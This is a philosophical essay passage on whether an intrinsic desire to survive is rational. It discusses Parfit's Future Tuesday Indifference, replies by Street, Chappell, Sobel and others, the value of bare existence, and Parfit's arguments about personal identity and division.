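The other companion case involves other people's suffering. A man with what Parfit calls Within-a-Mile Altruism cares greatly about everyone who lives less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone further away. He gives generously to the relief fund after a fire or flood within a mile, but gives nothing if the victims live a mile and a quarter away. He does this because their suffering matters less to him, not because he has adopted the limit as a sensible way to control his spending.

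Parfit says that caring more about one's own community is not irrational, and that caring about nobody else, though deplorable, may not be irrational either. So he thinks this generous neighbour is open to rational criticism that a completely callous man may escape. This makes sense only if the fault lies in the line the neighbour draws, since the callous man doesn't draw one.

The woman who would pay for the endless dreamless sleep wants to exist on all her future days alike, including Tuesdays and days more than a year away. Unless a critic can find another arbitrary line in her desire, they will have to argue that such an existence is not worth wanting. That argument would need something like Parfit's claim about the worse pain, which is the more controversial of his two explanations.

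### Street's defence of the indifferent man

Sharon Street defends the man in her paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She calls someone like him an "ideally coherent eccentric", a person whose values are bizarre but fit together and rest on no factual mistake. Richard Chappell summarises and criticises her defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to Chappell, Street distinguishes two ways to imagine what happens to the man when Tuesday arrives.

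The man may start to care about the pain when Tuesday begins. He then regrets booking the operation and tries to get out of it, while on every other day he tries to make sure it goes ahead. Street says the man is effectively at war with himself. Chappell adds that it is almost as if a new agent took over the body each Tuesday. Our unease might then be partly moral, because the man seems to be inflicting agony on someone who will object to it.

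This reading is closest to Parfit's text, since Parfit says that on Tuesdays the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. It also lets Humeans criticise the man for wasting money. Suppose he pays £10 on Monday to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, then another £10 on Tuesday morning to move it back. He has spent £20 to end up with the operation he started with. But he could prevent this by telling the surgeon on Monday to ignore anything he says on Tuesday. He would then avoid the second payment, but would suffer agony on Tuesday instead of mild pain on Wednesday. Most of us would think that he had made things worse for himself, so our objection can't be only to the waste.

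Alternatively, the man may stay indifferent on Tuesday itself. Street calls this man Indy. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he goes through a regular cycle that leaves him detached from pain on Tuesdays. He may have the painful sensation and be calm about it, like a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals. If so, he hardly suffers in the ordinary sense, and it seems sensible for him to book his operation for a Tuesday.

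Chappell objects that the day itself isn't why Indy is indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays. Indy suffers less on Tuesdays, and that may be what he cares about. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it was Tuesday. His Tuesday experiences therefore differ from those on other days, but the example was supposed to change only the date of the pain.

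Chappell therefore suggests a third way to imagine the man. His psychology is the same every day, and he discounts Tuesday pain because he thinks of it as *Tuesday* pain. If it is Tuesday but he believes it is Wednesday, pain is as agonising for him as on any other day.

Chappell then offers the man a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, either of which a machine can produce. On Tuesday, the machine would give him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary after making him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering.

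If Indy chooses moderate suffering on Wednesday over intense suffering on Tuesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays and was just lucky enough not to feel much of it. If he chooses the intense suffering on Tuesday, he no longer seems sensible. Chappell concludes that Street makes Indy look reasonable only by making him different from Parfit's man.

Street could object that the man minds the pain only because the machine has deceived him into thinking it is Wednesday, and that he might calm down if someone told him the date. But this doesn't help much, because nobody is going to tell him. He knows in advance that he will be deceived and that the pain will be agonising while it lasts.

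She would do better to accept that Chappell's man chooses the agony and deny that he is making a mistake. She could say that he is very unlike us, and that we are horrified because we judge him by what we care about. If values depend on what each person cares about, we can't expect him to share our judgement. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the attempt to make the man look reasonable. Readers would have to reject what seems obvious about the case to keep a theory of reasons that Parfit's example was supposed to make them doubt.

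### Agony on any day of the week

A man who cared about none of his future pain would draw no arbitrary line at all. Parfit turns to someone like this in *On What Matters* (2011), in what he calls the Agony Argument. Sobel sets it out as follows:

1. Each of us has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. Subjective theories, on which all reasons depend on our desires, cannot explain why everyone has this reason.
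3. So we should reject subjective theories.

Parfit defends the second step by imagining that he knows he will be in agony and, even after ideal deliberation, has no desire to avoid it. One objection is that this is impossible, because a feeling isn't agony unless the person badly wants it to stop. Parfit agrees that he will want the agony to stop when it comes, but replies that he may not care about it now. He takes subjective theories to be about what people want now, or would want now after ideal deliberation.

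Real people can be indifferent to pain they foresee. A man may be quite sure that he is going to hell, where he will desperately want to be somewhere else, and still have no desire to change his ways. Henry Sidgwick described such pain as "foreseen but not fore felt". Sobel thinks that a vivid and accurate impression of the pain would end most people's indifference, but he grants that it might not end everyone's.

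Michael Smith argued that subjectivists could criticise the Tuesday man for drawing arbitrary distinctions, which make his desires less coherent and unified. Parfit replied that a distinction is arbitrary only if no fact about the two things gives us a reason to prefer one of them. Anyone who says that distinguishing pains by weekday is arbitrary, but distinguishing them by amount is not, is already saying that the badness of a pain gives us a reason to care about it. He thought subjectivists had no right to say this.

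Sobel suggests that they could appeal to another principle, which he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle. If someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help herself get it. When Tuesday comes, the man will have a reason to escape the agony, because he will hate it. He therefore has a reason on Monday to book the operation for Wednesday. This argument relies only on what the man will care about later, not on whether pain is worth avoiding apart from anyone's attitude to it.

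Parfit might object that disliking a pain is not a desire, so subjectivists can't appeal to it. He points out that we can dislike only what we are feeling now, whereas we can want things in the future, and that dislikes, unlike desires, can't be satisfied. Sobel replies that these points show only that disliking a pain differs from some kinds of desire, so it could still be a desire of another kind. If it is, subjectivists should be happy to rely on it, because someone who dislikes a pain she is feeling knows exactly what it is like.

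Parfit might also object that Sobel dictates what people must want by requiring them to care about their future concerns. Sobel answers that subjectivists already accept some limits on rational preference. They usually say, for example, that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should prefer tea to milk. He adds that his principle gives people no guidance until they care about one thing more than another, and that they need no reason to care more about it. If critics still say that he has abandoned subjectivism, he advises subjectivists to keep the view and stop calling it subjectivism.

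Subjectivists disagree about whether they can accept the principle. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, notes that most of them, including Street, have held that only present desires give people reasons of their own. Shemmer thinks Sobel argues in a circle. Sobel says people should follow the principle because it serves their concerns. But it serves the man's future concerns, and the two sides disagree about whether those should matter to him on Monday.

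Sobel also says that we are the same people over time, so it isn't arbitrary for our reasons to depend on what we care about at other times. Shemmer replies that our reasons would then also depend on what we cared about in the past. He imagines a man who wanted, two years ago, to dig a ditch to protect his house from floods, but never did. A hurricane has since destroyed the house, and the old desire surely gives him no reason to dig now.

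It isn't always obvious that future concerns should count either. Shemmer imagines a scholar who expects to lose all his intellectual interests and spend his later life making money. The scholar sees nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't appeal to him now. It would be strange if he had to start working now towards a fortune he doesn't yet want. Shemmer concludes that future reasons only sometimes give us present reasons, and he thinks this is true even of future agony.

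The case of the scholar is a good objection to the general principle, but it is much harder to believe that the man facing agony has no reason to avoid it. Sobel notes that he could answer Parfit by restricting the principle to agony, but he thinks that if the restricted principle is true, something more general must explain why. One obvious explanation is that agony is worth avoiding in a way that poverty is not, even for someone who will later want to be rich. Accepting this explanation would bring Sobel close to the view he is trying to avoid.

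To apply Sobel's principle, we ask whether a person's choice now will frustrate something she cares about later. The woman in the endless sleep will never mind being there, because she won't mind anything. A man who turns down the sleep and ceases to exist won't be around to regret it, so the principle gives no ground for criticising either of them. If Parfit is right that some things are worth wanting or avoiding whatever people come to feel, a critic can still ask whether the sleep is one of them.

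### Deriving the desire to avoid agony

Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, gives subjectivists a different way to answer the Agony Argument. Parfit distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns *how* people choose, from substantive rationality, which also concerns *what* they choose. A person is procedurally rational if she fully imagines the effects of her choices, estimates probabilities correctly and avoids wishful thinking. Parfit says that subjectivists can require only procedural rationality, so they can't claim that any fully rational person would want to avoid future agony. Smith replies that subjectivists may be able to derive this claim from their general account of rationality, without assuming it at the start.

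Smith starts with two abilities of a rational person: forming beliefs for good reasons and acting to satisfy her desires. These can interfere with each other. A mother who badly wants her missing son to be alive may ignore strong evidence that he is dead. Smith thinks that a fully rational person's abilities would work together, and that this would require her to have certain intrinsic desires. She would want not to interfere with her own or anyone else's use of these abilities, now or later. She would also want to do what she could to ensure that everyone had them.

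Smith suggests that agony always prevents people from thinking and acting well, and this may be what makes it different from mere pain. A fully rational person would therefore want to avoid agony in order to keep using their abilities. The man with the Tuesday operation lacks this desire, but he would have it if he were fully rational. Smith can therefore say that the man has a reason to choose Wednesday, without assuming at the start that agony is worth avoiding.

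Smith only sketches this argument, and it is not clear that coherence requires so much. The mother needs some way to stop her hopes from distorting her beliefs, but it doesn't follow that she must care whether a stranger can think clearly.

Smith's argument also seems to give the wrong reason for avoiding agony on Tuesday. It implies that the man should avoid it because he won't be able to think straight, but most people would say that he should avoid it because of how much it will hurt. The argument would give him no reason to choose a slight toothache on Wednesday over a bad one on Tuesday if neither stopped him from thinking, yet Parfit's judgement that he should choose the slight one seems just as plausible in this case.

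If the argument did succeed, it would support an instrumental desire to survive. A fully rational woman would want to be able to think and act in the future, and she would want to live because she can't do either unless she is alive. Ten years of unconsciousness would do nothing to satisfy that desire to live.

### What one example can prove

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of *Reasons and Persons*, Adams (1989) agrees with Parfit that some ultimate aims are more rational than others. But he complains that Parfit does little to help readers find plausible and fairly general criteria for telling which aims are more rational.

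Parfit says that it is irrational to want what is in no respect worth wanting. This principle is general, but nobody can apply it without already knowing what is worth wanting. His remarks about arbitrary lines look more useful, because we often don't need to decide what is valuable to see that someone is drawing a line. But they give us no way to identify which lines are arbitrary. For example, a woman may care more about being well on her birthday than on the day after, and may even accept a slightly worse cold the next day in exchange. Her birthday is only a date, yet few people would call her irrational. Parfit could reply that the day means something to her, but to use that answer we would have to know which meanings can justify a preference, and the Tuesday case doesn't show this.

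Adams makes a similar point about pain. Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to other sensations, such as the smell of eucalyptus. Nearly everyone would agree that pain deserves this treatment, but Adams points out that Parfit has no argument for it and is relying on intuition.

The example still matters. Hume's followers claim that no intrinsic pattern of concern could be irrational, and one clear exception would refute this claim, just as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. We can recognise a black swan without a theory of what makes swans black, and we could likewise recognise an irrational concern without a theory of what makes it irrational. If the man's indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational in itself, Hume's followers are wrong.

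It doesn't follow that any other intrinsic desire is irrational. The man prefers agony to mild pain, whereas the woman who would pay for the endless sleep is not choosing pain at all. If Parfit's argument works, she can't defend her desire merely by saying that intrinsic desires are beyond criticism. But anyone who thinks she is mistaken must still explain why existing is not worth wanting for its own sake.

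## Whether going on existing is worth wanting for its own sake

A critic who accepts Parfit's argument can ask whether survival itself is in any respect worth wanting, and whether the bare desire for it draws an arbitrary line. The answers depend a good deal on what kind of existence someone wants and for how long.

Parfit's examples show that he sets a low standard for what is worth wanting. In *Reasons and Persons* he discusses the urge to jump that many people feel at the edge of a precipice, though they have no wish to die. Some want to soar through the air, and he thinks this is worth wanting, since it makes sense to envy birds. Others want to jump without wanting to soar, and he says their desire may be irrational.

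Parfit also approves of some whims. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, just because he likes the idea, and who tries to smuggle some onto the next rocket. Parfit calls this an excellent whim, though he says wanting parsley in the sea would be a poor one. So a thing can be worth wanting in some respect just because the idea of it is appealing, even if getting it would do nobody any good.

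### Surviving without waking up

The desire of the woman who would pay for an endless dreamless sleep is the easiest to criticize. In his essay "Death" (1970), Nagel says that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and falling into a coma, then dying twenty years later without waking. In *The value of staying alive* (2001), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that the value of staying alive depends on what one's life would contain, such as activities, relationships and experiences. The sleep contains none of these. Edward (2022), in *Euthanasia and well-being*, reports that Raz later called the vegetative life "an easy case" of a life not worth living.

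Nagel's remark is about what most people prefer, and they could be wrong. But it is hard to name anything that makes the sleep better than not existing, unless the mere idea of still being there has some appeal, as the idea of parsley on the moon might. If it has none, the woman wants something that is in no respect worth wanting. By Parfit's standards, that is a lesser fault than wanting something worth avoiding. The sleep isn't worth avoiding, because it won't hurt her, and she doesn't draw an arbitrary line either.

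She may also be making a mistake that Hume would recognise. McMahan (1988), in *Death and the Value of Life*, holds that a person who irreversibly loses consciousness ceases to exist, even if her organism goes on living. If he is right, the woman is paying to preserve a body that will outlast her. She could avoid this mistake by asking for a sleep from which doctors could wake her but never will. However, it is hard to believe that the mere possibility of being woken makes the sleep any more worth having.

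### Surviving in agony

A man who would rather live for years in unrelieved agony than die seems to be making a worse mistake. But he hates the pain and would get rid of it if he could, unlike Parfit's imagined person who wants to suffer great pain. He wants to exist, and he can't do so without the pain.

Parfit's claim about preferring the worse of two pains doesn't settle the case either, because the man's alternative to agony is no experience at all. Most people would say that agony is worse than no experience, and even Nagel, who thinks highly of being alive, grants that enough suffering can outweigh its benefits. If so, the man prefers something worth avoiding on the whole. He needs a good reason for that preference, and the bare fact that he would exist doesn't seem to be one.

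But this criticism is about how much he will endure to go on existing. It would not apply to another man who had the same intrinsic desire but let the pain outweigh it.

Raz was more lenient. In a lecture that Edward discusses, he considered people in unremitting great pain, some of whom choose to live and others to die, and could not see what mistake either group was making. His solution was that choosing to live makes such a life worth living. Edward objects that this conflicts with Raz's claim in *The Morality of Freedom* that people adopt goals because they believe the goals have some value apart from being chosen. If the choice creates the value, it is unclear what value the chooser saw in living before making the choice.

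Edward notes that Raz did mention goals such a person might have, like simply experiencing the world. This is a better answer, because experiencing the world could be worth a lot of pain to someone. But it doesn't help a man who only wants to exist, since he would want to exist just as much if he could experience nothing.

### Surviving until Tuesday

Suppose a man wants to exist for its own sake through next Tuesday but doesn't care whether he exists on Wednesday, though he expects the two days to be much the same. His desire draws an arbitrary line, because the date has no more to do with the worth of existing on a given day than with the badness of a pain. If his daughter were getting married on Tuesday, he would have a reason to care about that day in particular, but then he would want to be at the wedding, not merely to exist.

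Wanting life to go on only up to a certain point isn't always arbitrary. Parfit repeats a claim that some Japanese couples, at the height of ecstasy, have leapt to their deaths because they wanted their lives to end at the best point. He says that this desire is unusual but not clearly irrational, since they can plausibly regard the natural decay of their ecstasy as well worth avoiding. They choose the point where their lives start to get worse. One can still think that they are badly mistaken, because they might have had decades of ordinary happiness afterwards. But that objection is about what they would lose, and it doesn't show that their choice is arbitrary, because they haven't drawn a line between two similar days.

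The Tuesday man could get rid of the arbitrary line by starting to care about Wednesday or by ceasing to care about Monday. Either change would make him consistent, so criticizing the line as arbitrary can't show whether existing is worth wanting on any day.

Even the ordinary desire to survive may treat the future differently from the past. The woman who would pay for ten more unconscious years probably wouldn't care if she learned that she had already spent ten extra years in a coma before her earliest memory. A critic could call this arbitrary, since the two periods differ only in when they occur. But almost everyone would rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them, so the critic would have to condemn far more than the desire to survive.

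### An empty afternoon

The hardest case for a critic is a conscious life on which nothing else depends. Suppose a successor will take care of all a woman's other aims, and she can have one more afternoon awake. She will sit in a plain room, neither comfortable nor uncomfortable, neither bored nor amused. Her desire for the afternoon doesn't depend on an arbitrary distinction. Nagel and Raz disagree about whether the afternoon is in any respect worth wanting.

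Nagel thinks going on existing is worth wanting for its own sake. In a passage quoted in *Stoic Reflections on Thomas Nagel’s Account of Death*, he says that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive" rather than neutral. Life can therefore be worth living even when bad experiences outweigh good ones. He regards perceiving, wanting, doing and thinking as benefits in themselves, even though misery also requires them, and he thinks more of them is better than less.

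Raz holds that life is a precondition of good things and normally a conditional good, but that it isn't good unconditionally and in itself. On this view, living through an afternoon with nothing good in it is worth nothing. Cholbi (2016), answering a reader's question, also says he can think of no compelling reason to believe that merely being alive is valuable. He thinks people who exclaim that it's great to be alive are not praising life apart from its quality.

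Raz and Nagel may disagree less than they seem to. Raz counts experiences as part of the content of a life, so he could agree that it is worth something for the woman to see the light move across the wall, and attribute that worth to what she sees. He would then disagree with Nagel only about whether awareness is worth having even when nothing one is aware of has any worth.

Everyday choices suggest that going on existing isn't worth much for its own sake. On a dull ten-hour flight, many passengers would happily sleep the whole way, even if they were not tired and would sleep no less that night. They would give up ten hours of experience, and few would feel they had lost anything. Nagel could reply that the boredom outweighs the value of being awake, but that value would have to be small if mild boredom can outweigh it.

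If being awake in the plain room has even a small value, that is enough to defend the woman's wish for the afternoon against Parfit's charge. The woman who wants the endless sleep cannot use this defence, because on Nagel's view the value lies in experience.

### Wanting to live for the sake of other things

Bernard Williams thinks people's reasons to live come from what they want to do with their lives. His paper "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept at the age of forty-two for three hundred years. Everything bores her, and in the end she refuses to drink the elixir again. Williams thinks she has no categorical desires left to give her a reason to go on living. If existing were worth wanting for its own sake, she would still have some reason to drink, though her boredom might outweigh it.

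Cochrane, in *Fear of Death and the Will to Live*, says that the will to live is simply the sum of a person's categorical desires. He rejects Schopenhauer's view that it is a deeper drive that produces other desires. Schopenhauer argued that life is short and has little value, so our attachment to it could only come from a blind will to live. Cochrane replies that people with short, poor lives have many unsatisfied desires, which are enough to explain why they want more life. When he examines himself, he finds desires for specific things.

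Introspection is weak evidence on this point, because someone with many projects would seldom notice that they also had a bare desire to survive.

Making reasons to live depend on desires also creates a problem. A bereaved teenager may want nothing for a year and then have fifty good years. It seems that she had a reason to live during that first year, and that it came from the life ahead of her. Williams could reply that she would have wanted some of that life if she could have imagined it properly. But her grief might have stopped her from caring about it however well she imagined it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related dispute, in which Nagel holds that death is an evil whenever it comes, while Williams thinks it is good that we are not immortal, because we could not stay meaningfully attached to life forever.

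Williams's view doesn't help a critic of the bare desire to survive. That desire is categorical by his definition, so a woman who has no projects left but still wants to exist has a reason to go on. Williams can explain why most people don't need the desire, but he has no grounds for telling her that existing is not worth wanting.

### Life as a good in itself

John Finnis and other New Natural Law theorists count human life among the basic goods, which are worth pursuing for their own sake. They accept that life is also useful for getting everything else. If they are right, even the endless sleep is worth something, because the woman will still be alive, and a critic can at most say that she is giving up too much for it.

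*Human Life as a Basic Good* argues that the school can't defend this claim within its own framework, and that the claim is false on a wider, "eudaimonistic" view that its members have to accept. On such a view, things are good for people because they contribute to a flourishing life, and it is hard to see what an endless sleep contributes to one. A follower of Finnis could answer that a poor share in a good is still a share, just as a beginner who knows a little chemistry has some knowledge. The sleeper, though, has only a working body, and the two sides disagree about whether that is worth having, so the comparison with knowledge doesn't advance the argument much.

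Ho (2017), in *Well-being is Survival*, claims that survival is the *only* thing that benefits any living creature for its own sake. By survival he means the activity in which a living body, as a whole, sustains itself. He rejects the more familiar view, inspired by Aristotle, that a creature benefits by flourishing as a member of its species. Wings that helped a rabbit find food more quickly would benefit her, even though having wings is no part of being a good rabbit. Ho thinks that friendship, art and pleasure benefit us as digestion does, by helping us survive.

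He defends part of this with a story about a daffodil called Daffy. Survival is good for Daffy in itself, he says. If she became able to feel pleasure, it would be strange for survival to immediately become a mere means to pleasure, and then become good in itself again when she lost the ability. So survival should be good in itself for human beings too, even if pleasure is as well.

The story works only if survival was good for the daffodil in a sense that bears on what anyone should want. Water is good for a daffodil, but oil is good for an engine, and nobody concludes that running smoothly is worth wanting for the engine's own sake. Ho might reply that an engine isn't alive. But he also denies that we must desire for its own sake whatever benefits us in itself. This keeps his theory consistent with the fact that most people would see no point in the sleep, but it means he could be right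 about benefit without showing that anyone ought to want to survive.

Pain raises a further difficulty for Ho, who accepts that it can be prudent for a terminally ill person in severe pain to end her life. He says that people can pursue survival only under certain conditions, and that how to weigh goods against each other is a separate question from what benefits us in itself. But if pain is bad for her only because it makes her less likely to survive, she can't gain anything by dying sooner. The natural explanation of why her choice can be prudent is that avoiding agony matters for its own sake.

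Others argue that life must be the ultimate value because values have to end somewhere. *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* quotes Aristotle's remark that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, desire would be "empty and futile", and a similar claim by the novelist Ayn Rand. This is a reason to think that whatever a person wants as a means ultimately serves something she wants for itself, but not that it all serves the same end. A novelist may want to write her book for its own sake, and want to stay alive only so that she can write it.

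### De Ray's argument that naturalists can't rationally want to live

If the value of staying alive depends on what fills it, people may need some assurance that what fills it is good enough. De Ray (2022), in *Is the desire for life rational?*, argues that only believers in God can have this assurance. By "naturalism" he means the view that there is nothing supernatural. He reasons as follows:

1. The desire for life is rational.
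2. It is irrational unless we have strong reasons to believe that life is worthwhile, meaning that its benefits outweigh its costs.
3. If naturalism is true, we have no such reasons.
4. So if naturalism is true, the desire for life is irrational.
5. So naturalism is false.

De Ray supports step 2 with the example of a gadget. If you discover that you want it only because of manipulative advertising, and that you have no good reason to think it worth buying, you will conclude that you should stop wanting it. For step 3, he says nobody could add up all the pleasures and pains in a life. Our memories of them are unreliable, any of us could suffer a disaster tomorrow, and there is no common scale for weighing a good career against a failed marriage. A believer doesn't have to do the sum, because a perfectly good God would make sure human lives were worthwhile.

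He makes an exception to step 2 for intrinsic desires. People can't give a further reason for wanting to be happy, and they are not irrational for that. But he thinks the desire for life is not intrinsic, because if it were, we would prefer spending the rest of our lives in a dreamless sleep to being annihilated, and we don't.

This test suggests that few people have a bare desire to survive. But someone who agreed with Nagel might want *conscious* life for its own sake, and would be indifferent between the sleep and annihilation. That desire would still be intrinsic, so it would fall under de Ray's exception and his argument would not apply.

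The exception also has the odd result that someone who wants to live for her friends must show that the good they bring outweighs her griefs, while someone who wants the endless sleep for its own sake doesn't have to justify her desire. De Ray's example doesn't support this difference. Perhaps we need no further reason to want happiness because it is so obviously worth having, and not because every intrinsic desire is exempt. Anyone persuaded by Parfit's Tuesday example will think that some intrinsic desires are not exempt.

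Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. It may be impossible to draw up a full account of a life, but people can have good reasons without one. If a woman asked herself every evening for a year whether she was glad to have lived that day, and on most days she was, she would have some evidence about the next year. In reply to a similar suggestion, De Ray says that tragedies, and the risk of them, give us reason to doubt any impression that life is worthwhile. But days that people are glad of are evidence too, so he would have to show that the tragedies count for more.

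He seems to assume as much himself when he defends step 1. He says we ought to save a drowning man called Bob, even if Bob would die painlessly and without knowing it. He suggests that letting Bob die would deprive him of goods such as relationships and projects. If we had no idea whether these outweighed the bad things in Bob's future, we couldn't say that pulling him out did him any good.

Uncertainty can even be a reason to stay alive. *The Option Value of Life* (Burri, 2019) argues that when people don't know how things will turn out, staying alive often has a positive option value compared with dying right away. Suppose, using invented figures, that a patient's remaining years are equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her. If she had to accept them all in advance, they would be worth nothing on average. But suppose she can accept treatment for a few months, find out which it will be,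 and refuse further treatment if the news is bad, in which case those months will have been worth −1 to her. Accepting is then worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1, or 4.5, on average. Refusing now would give up that chance. This gives her a reason to want to live that doesn't depend on believing in God or on showing that the good in her life will outweigh the bad. The reason is instrumental, so it wouldn't make the endless sleep worth anything.

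### How much a whim may cost

The woman who wants the sleep might admit that it would do her no good, but say that she just likes the idea of still being around in a thousand years, as someone might like the idea of a very old tree. Her desire seems no worse than wanting parsley on the moon. Parfit would presumably have to decide whether it was an excellent whim or a poor one, and he gives no rule for telling them apart. As long as she would pay only a few pence for the sleep, there is little point in arguing with her.

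It would be different if she sold her house. The man with the parsley would also stop being charming if he spent his children's school fees on a rocket. The idea of parsley on the moon would be just as appealing, but not enough to justify the cost. A critic can therefore accept that someone wants to exist for its own sake and still say that she wants it too much. In the successor test, this means that the weight *s* she gives to her own survival is greater than survival is worth.

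It is much easier to show that existing is not worth every sacrifice than to show that it is worth nothing. The critic could accept everything Nagel says about the value of experience and still object when a man chooses years of agony, or gives up every friendship to live a little longer.

Hume's followers can't make this complaint, however. On their view the strength of a basic desire is a fact about the person, and survival has no worth of its own, so the desire can't be stronger than survival deserves. If the man would rather keep his friends, they can point that out, but if he really does want to survive more than he wants anything else, they have no further objection. Criticising the strength of the desire and not its existence depends on Parfit's view that a desire more open to criticism provides a weaker reason for acting, so it is less of a compromise between Hume and Parfit than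 it may sound.

The sacrifices made for a desire to exist are also harder to keep small than those made for most whims. The man can forget about the parsley once it is on the moon, but someone who wants to go on existing has to secure one year after another without end. If her desire only breaks ties in favour of existing, it is a harmless whim. If she would give up a little for it every year for ever, she may give up more in total than she would have agreed to at the start.

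### Whether reason requires the desire

Parfit also allows that reason may require some desires. He describes, for example, a theory on which everyone is rationally required to care about morality and about other people's needs, so that they have a reason to help even if they don't care. Someone might say the same about survival, and conclude that a person with no intrinsic desire to survive ought to have one.

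A novelist might want her book, her garden and her summers, but place no value on existing without them. These give her strong reasons to stay alive. If only the contents of a life matter, she fails to want nothing that is worth wanting. If bare awareness is worth a little, as Nagel's view implies, she fails to want something of slight value. But that can't be enough to make her irrational, since parsley on the moon is also worth wanting in some respect, and nobody has to want it. A critic would need to show that existing matters so much that indifference to it is a mistake, as indifference to agony seems to be. None of the arguments for the value of bare existence shows this.

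Parfit could also criticise someone who cares about nothing in her future, but for not caring about the good things to come rather than for failing to want existence for its own sake. People with suicidal depression can lose the will to live, and Cochrane notes that they may later regain it. The good things they come to care about again may have been available to them the whole time.

Losing the will to live is not always a mistake, though. Cochrane cites studies in which people's ratings of their own will to live tended to fall as death approached. He thinks dying people can encourage this decline by giving up plans beyond the near future, and may then face death without fear. A man who has finished his work and said goodbye to his family does not seem irrational if he no longer minds whether he lives another month.

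Cochrane accepts that this has a drawback. He says that leaving a child behind is a genuine tragedy, and that other people can ease it by promising that the child will manage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that attempts to make death less harmful by changing our attitudes may backfire if taken to extremes. A healthy woman of thirty could protect herself from death's harms by ceasing to love anyone, but she would give up much of what made her life worth living.

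A stronger claim is that nobody could reason without some attachment to life. According to a notice published by Wordtrade, one book argues that the fear of death neither follows nor fails to follow from reason, but underlies reasoning and helps to show why people must accept certain facts as reasons for acting. This might be true of human beings, but it is less plausible for every possible agent. The software agent that catalogues photographs of stars can weigh evidence and choose effective means, and it will hand over to its duplicate without asking for anything in return.

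## What the desire is for when a being can be copied or divided

A program that catalogues stars might let its duplicate take over because it doesn't care which of them exists. A being that does care has to know what would count as still existing, and copying makes this hard to say. Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* that most people are wrong about what their survival consists in. If he is right, some of those who want to survive want something they could never have had.

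### What keeps a person the same

Parfit is a reductionist about personal identity. He thinks a person's continued existence just consists in facts about a brain and body and a series of thoughts, memories and intentions, and that one could describe all these facts without saying that they belong to a single person. Some of his opponents believe that each of us is a soul, or some other entity separate from the brain and body. Others don't believe in such entities but still regard identity as a further fact, beyond those Parfit lists.

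Parfit compares people with clubs. Suppose that a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start meeting again under the same name and rules. If the rules don't cover this case, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even though we could know everything that happened. Parfit calls such a question "empty".

Most people can't believe that "Am I about to die?" could be an empty question. To challenge this, Parfit imagines surgeons who can replace any proportion of his cells, so that whoever wakes up is a little or a lot like Greta Garbo. He survives if they replace a few cells but not if they replace them all. If there were always an answer, a single cell somewhere in between would make the difference between life and death, which Parfit finds incredible. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, adds that if the change is gradual, Parfit's concern for the person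 who wakes up should also fade gradually.

A believer in souls can insist that there is a sharp but undetectable line between surviving and not surviving. But a soul that stays the same through any change of memory and character could also be swapped for another without any such change. Chappell points out that this might be happening to all of us every minute without anyone noticing.

If personal identity involves no further fact, a woman's main links with herself tomorrow are psychological. She will remember today, carry out some of today's intentions and keep most of her character. Parfit calls direct links like these "connectedness" and overlapping chains of them "continuity". At ninety, she may remember nothing of being six. But if she remembers being fifty, at fifty she remembered being twenty, and at twenty she remembered being six, then she is continuous with the child, though barely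 connected to her.

### Dividing a brain in two

Parfit's best-known argument about identity also involves surgery. He imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, and so are his brothers' brains. He assumes that each half of his brain can do everything the whole can, and that surgeons can connect half a brain to a new body. He admits that this will probably never be possible, but he is only asking what we should think if it were.

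1. Parfit would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's body.
2. People have survived with only half of their brain working, so he would also survive if surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other.
3. Suppose instead that they move both halves, one into each brother's body. Two people wake up with his memories and character, and each believes that he is Parfit.
4. These are two different people, who could live on opposite sides of the world. Parfit can't be the same person as both.
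5. Nothing could make him one of them rather than the other, so he is neither.
6. But his relation to each is just what it would have been if the other half had failed to survive, and in that case he would have lived.
7. So he loses nothing that matters in ordinary survival, even though neither survivor is him.

Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compares someone who regards division as death to someone who hears of a drug that would double his remaining years and thinks taking it would kill him.

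Parfit concludes that psychological continuity and connectedness matter, and identity doesn't. On his view, identity is this psychological relation plus the condition that it holds with only one future person. That condition can make a small difference. If he divided, both survivors would want to write the book he was planning, and neither could have the undivided attention of the woman he loves. But these are drawbacks of having too many survivors, and they are nothing like being dead.

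Chappell reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that what matters in survival depends only on the present person, the future person and the relation between them. The second is that identity also depends on whether there is a second survivor. One could reject the first premise, since people care about things that depend on others, as when a runner wants to come first or a mother wants to be her daughter's only mother. But someone who cared about identity above all should beg the surgeon to destroy half of her brain, so that she would survive as the person with the other half, and hardly anyone would ask for that.

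The philosopher David Lewis thought that two people had been there all along, sharing one body until the operation, much as conjoined twins share an organ. On his view, no one ceases to exist in the operation. Chappell suspects that Lewis and Parfit disagree only about words, since Lewis accepts that it is up to us how much continuity makes a single person.

Parfit's conclusion changes what the successor test can show. Suppose the novelist wants to write her book herself, and her successor would have her memories, character and half-formed plans for the last chapter. Parfit would say that if the successor finishes the book, she has everything worth having in finishing it herself, whether or not the successor counts as her. If she still refuses the successor, she must want something other than psychological continuity.

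### When the desire rests on a false belief

We can make the argument from personal identity without a view about value, so it avoids the objection that Hume's followers will raise to the claim that existence isn't worth wanting for its own sake. Suppose a woman wants to be alive in 2080 because she thinks that something in her, distinct from her brain and memories, will either be there to see it or not. If there is no such thing, her desire rests on a false belief, and even Hume would let us call it unreasonable.

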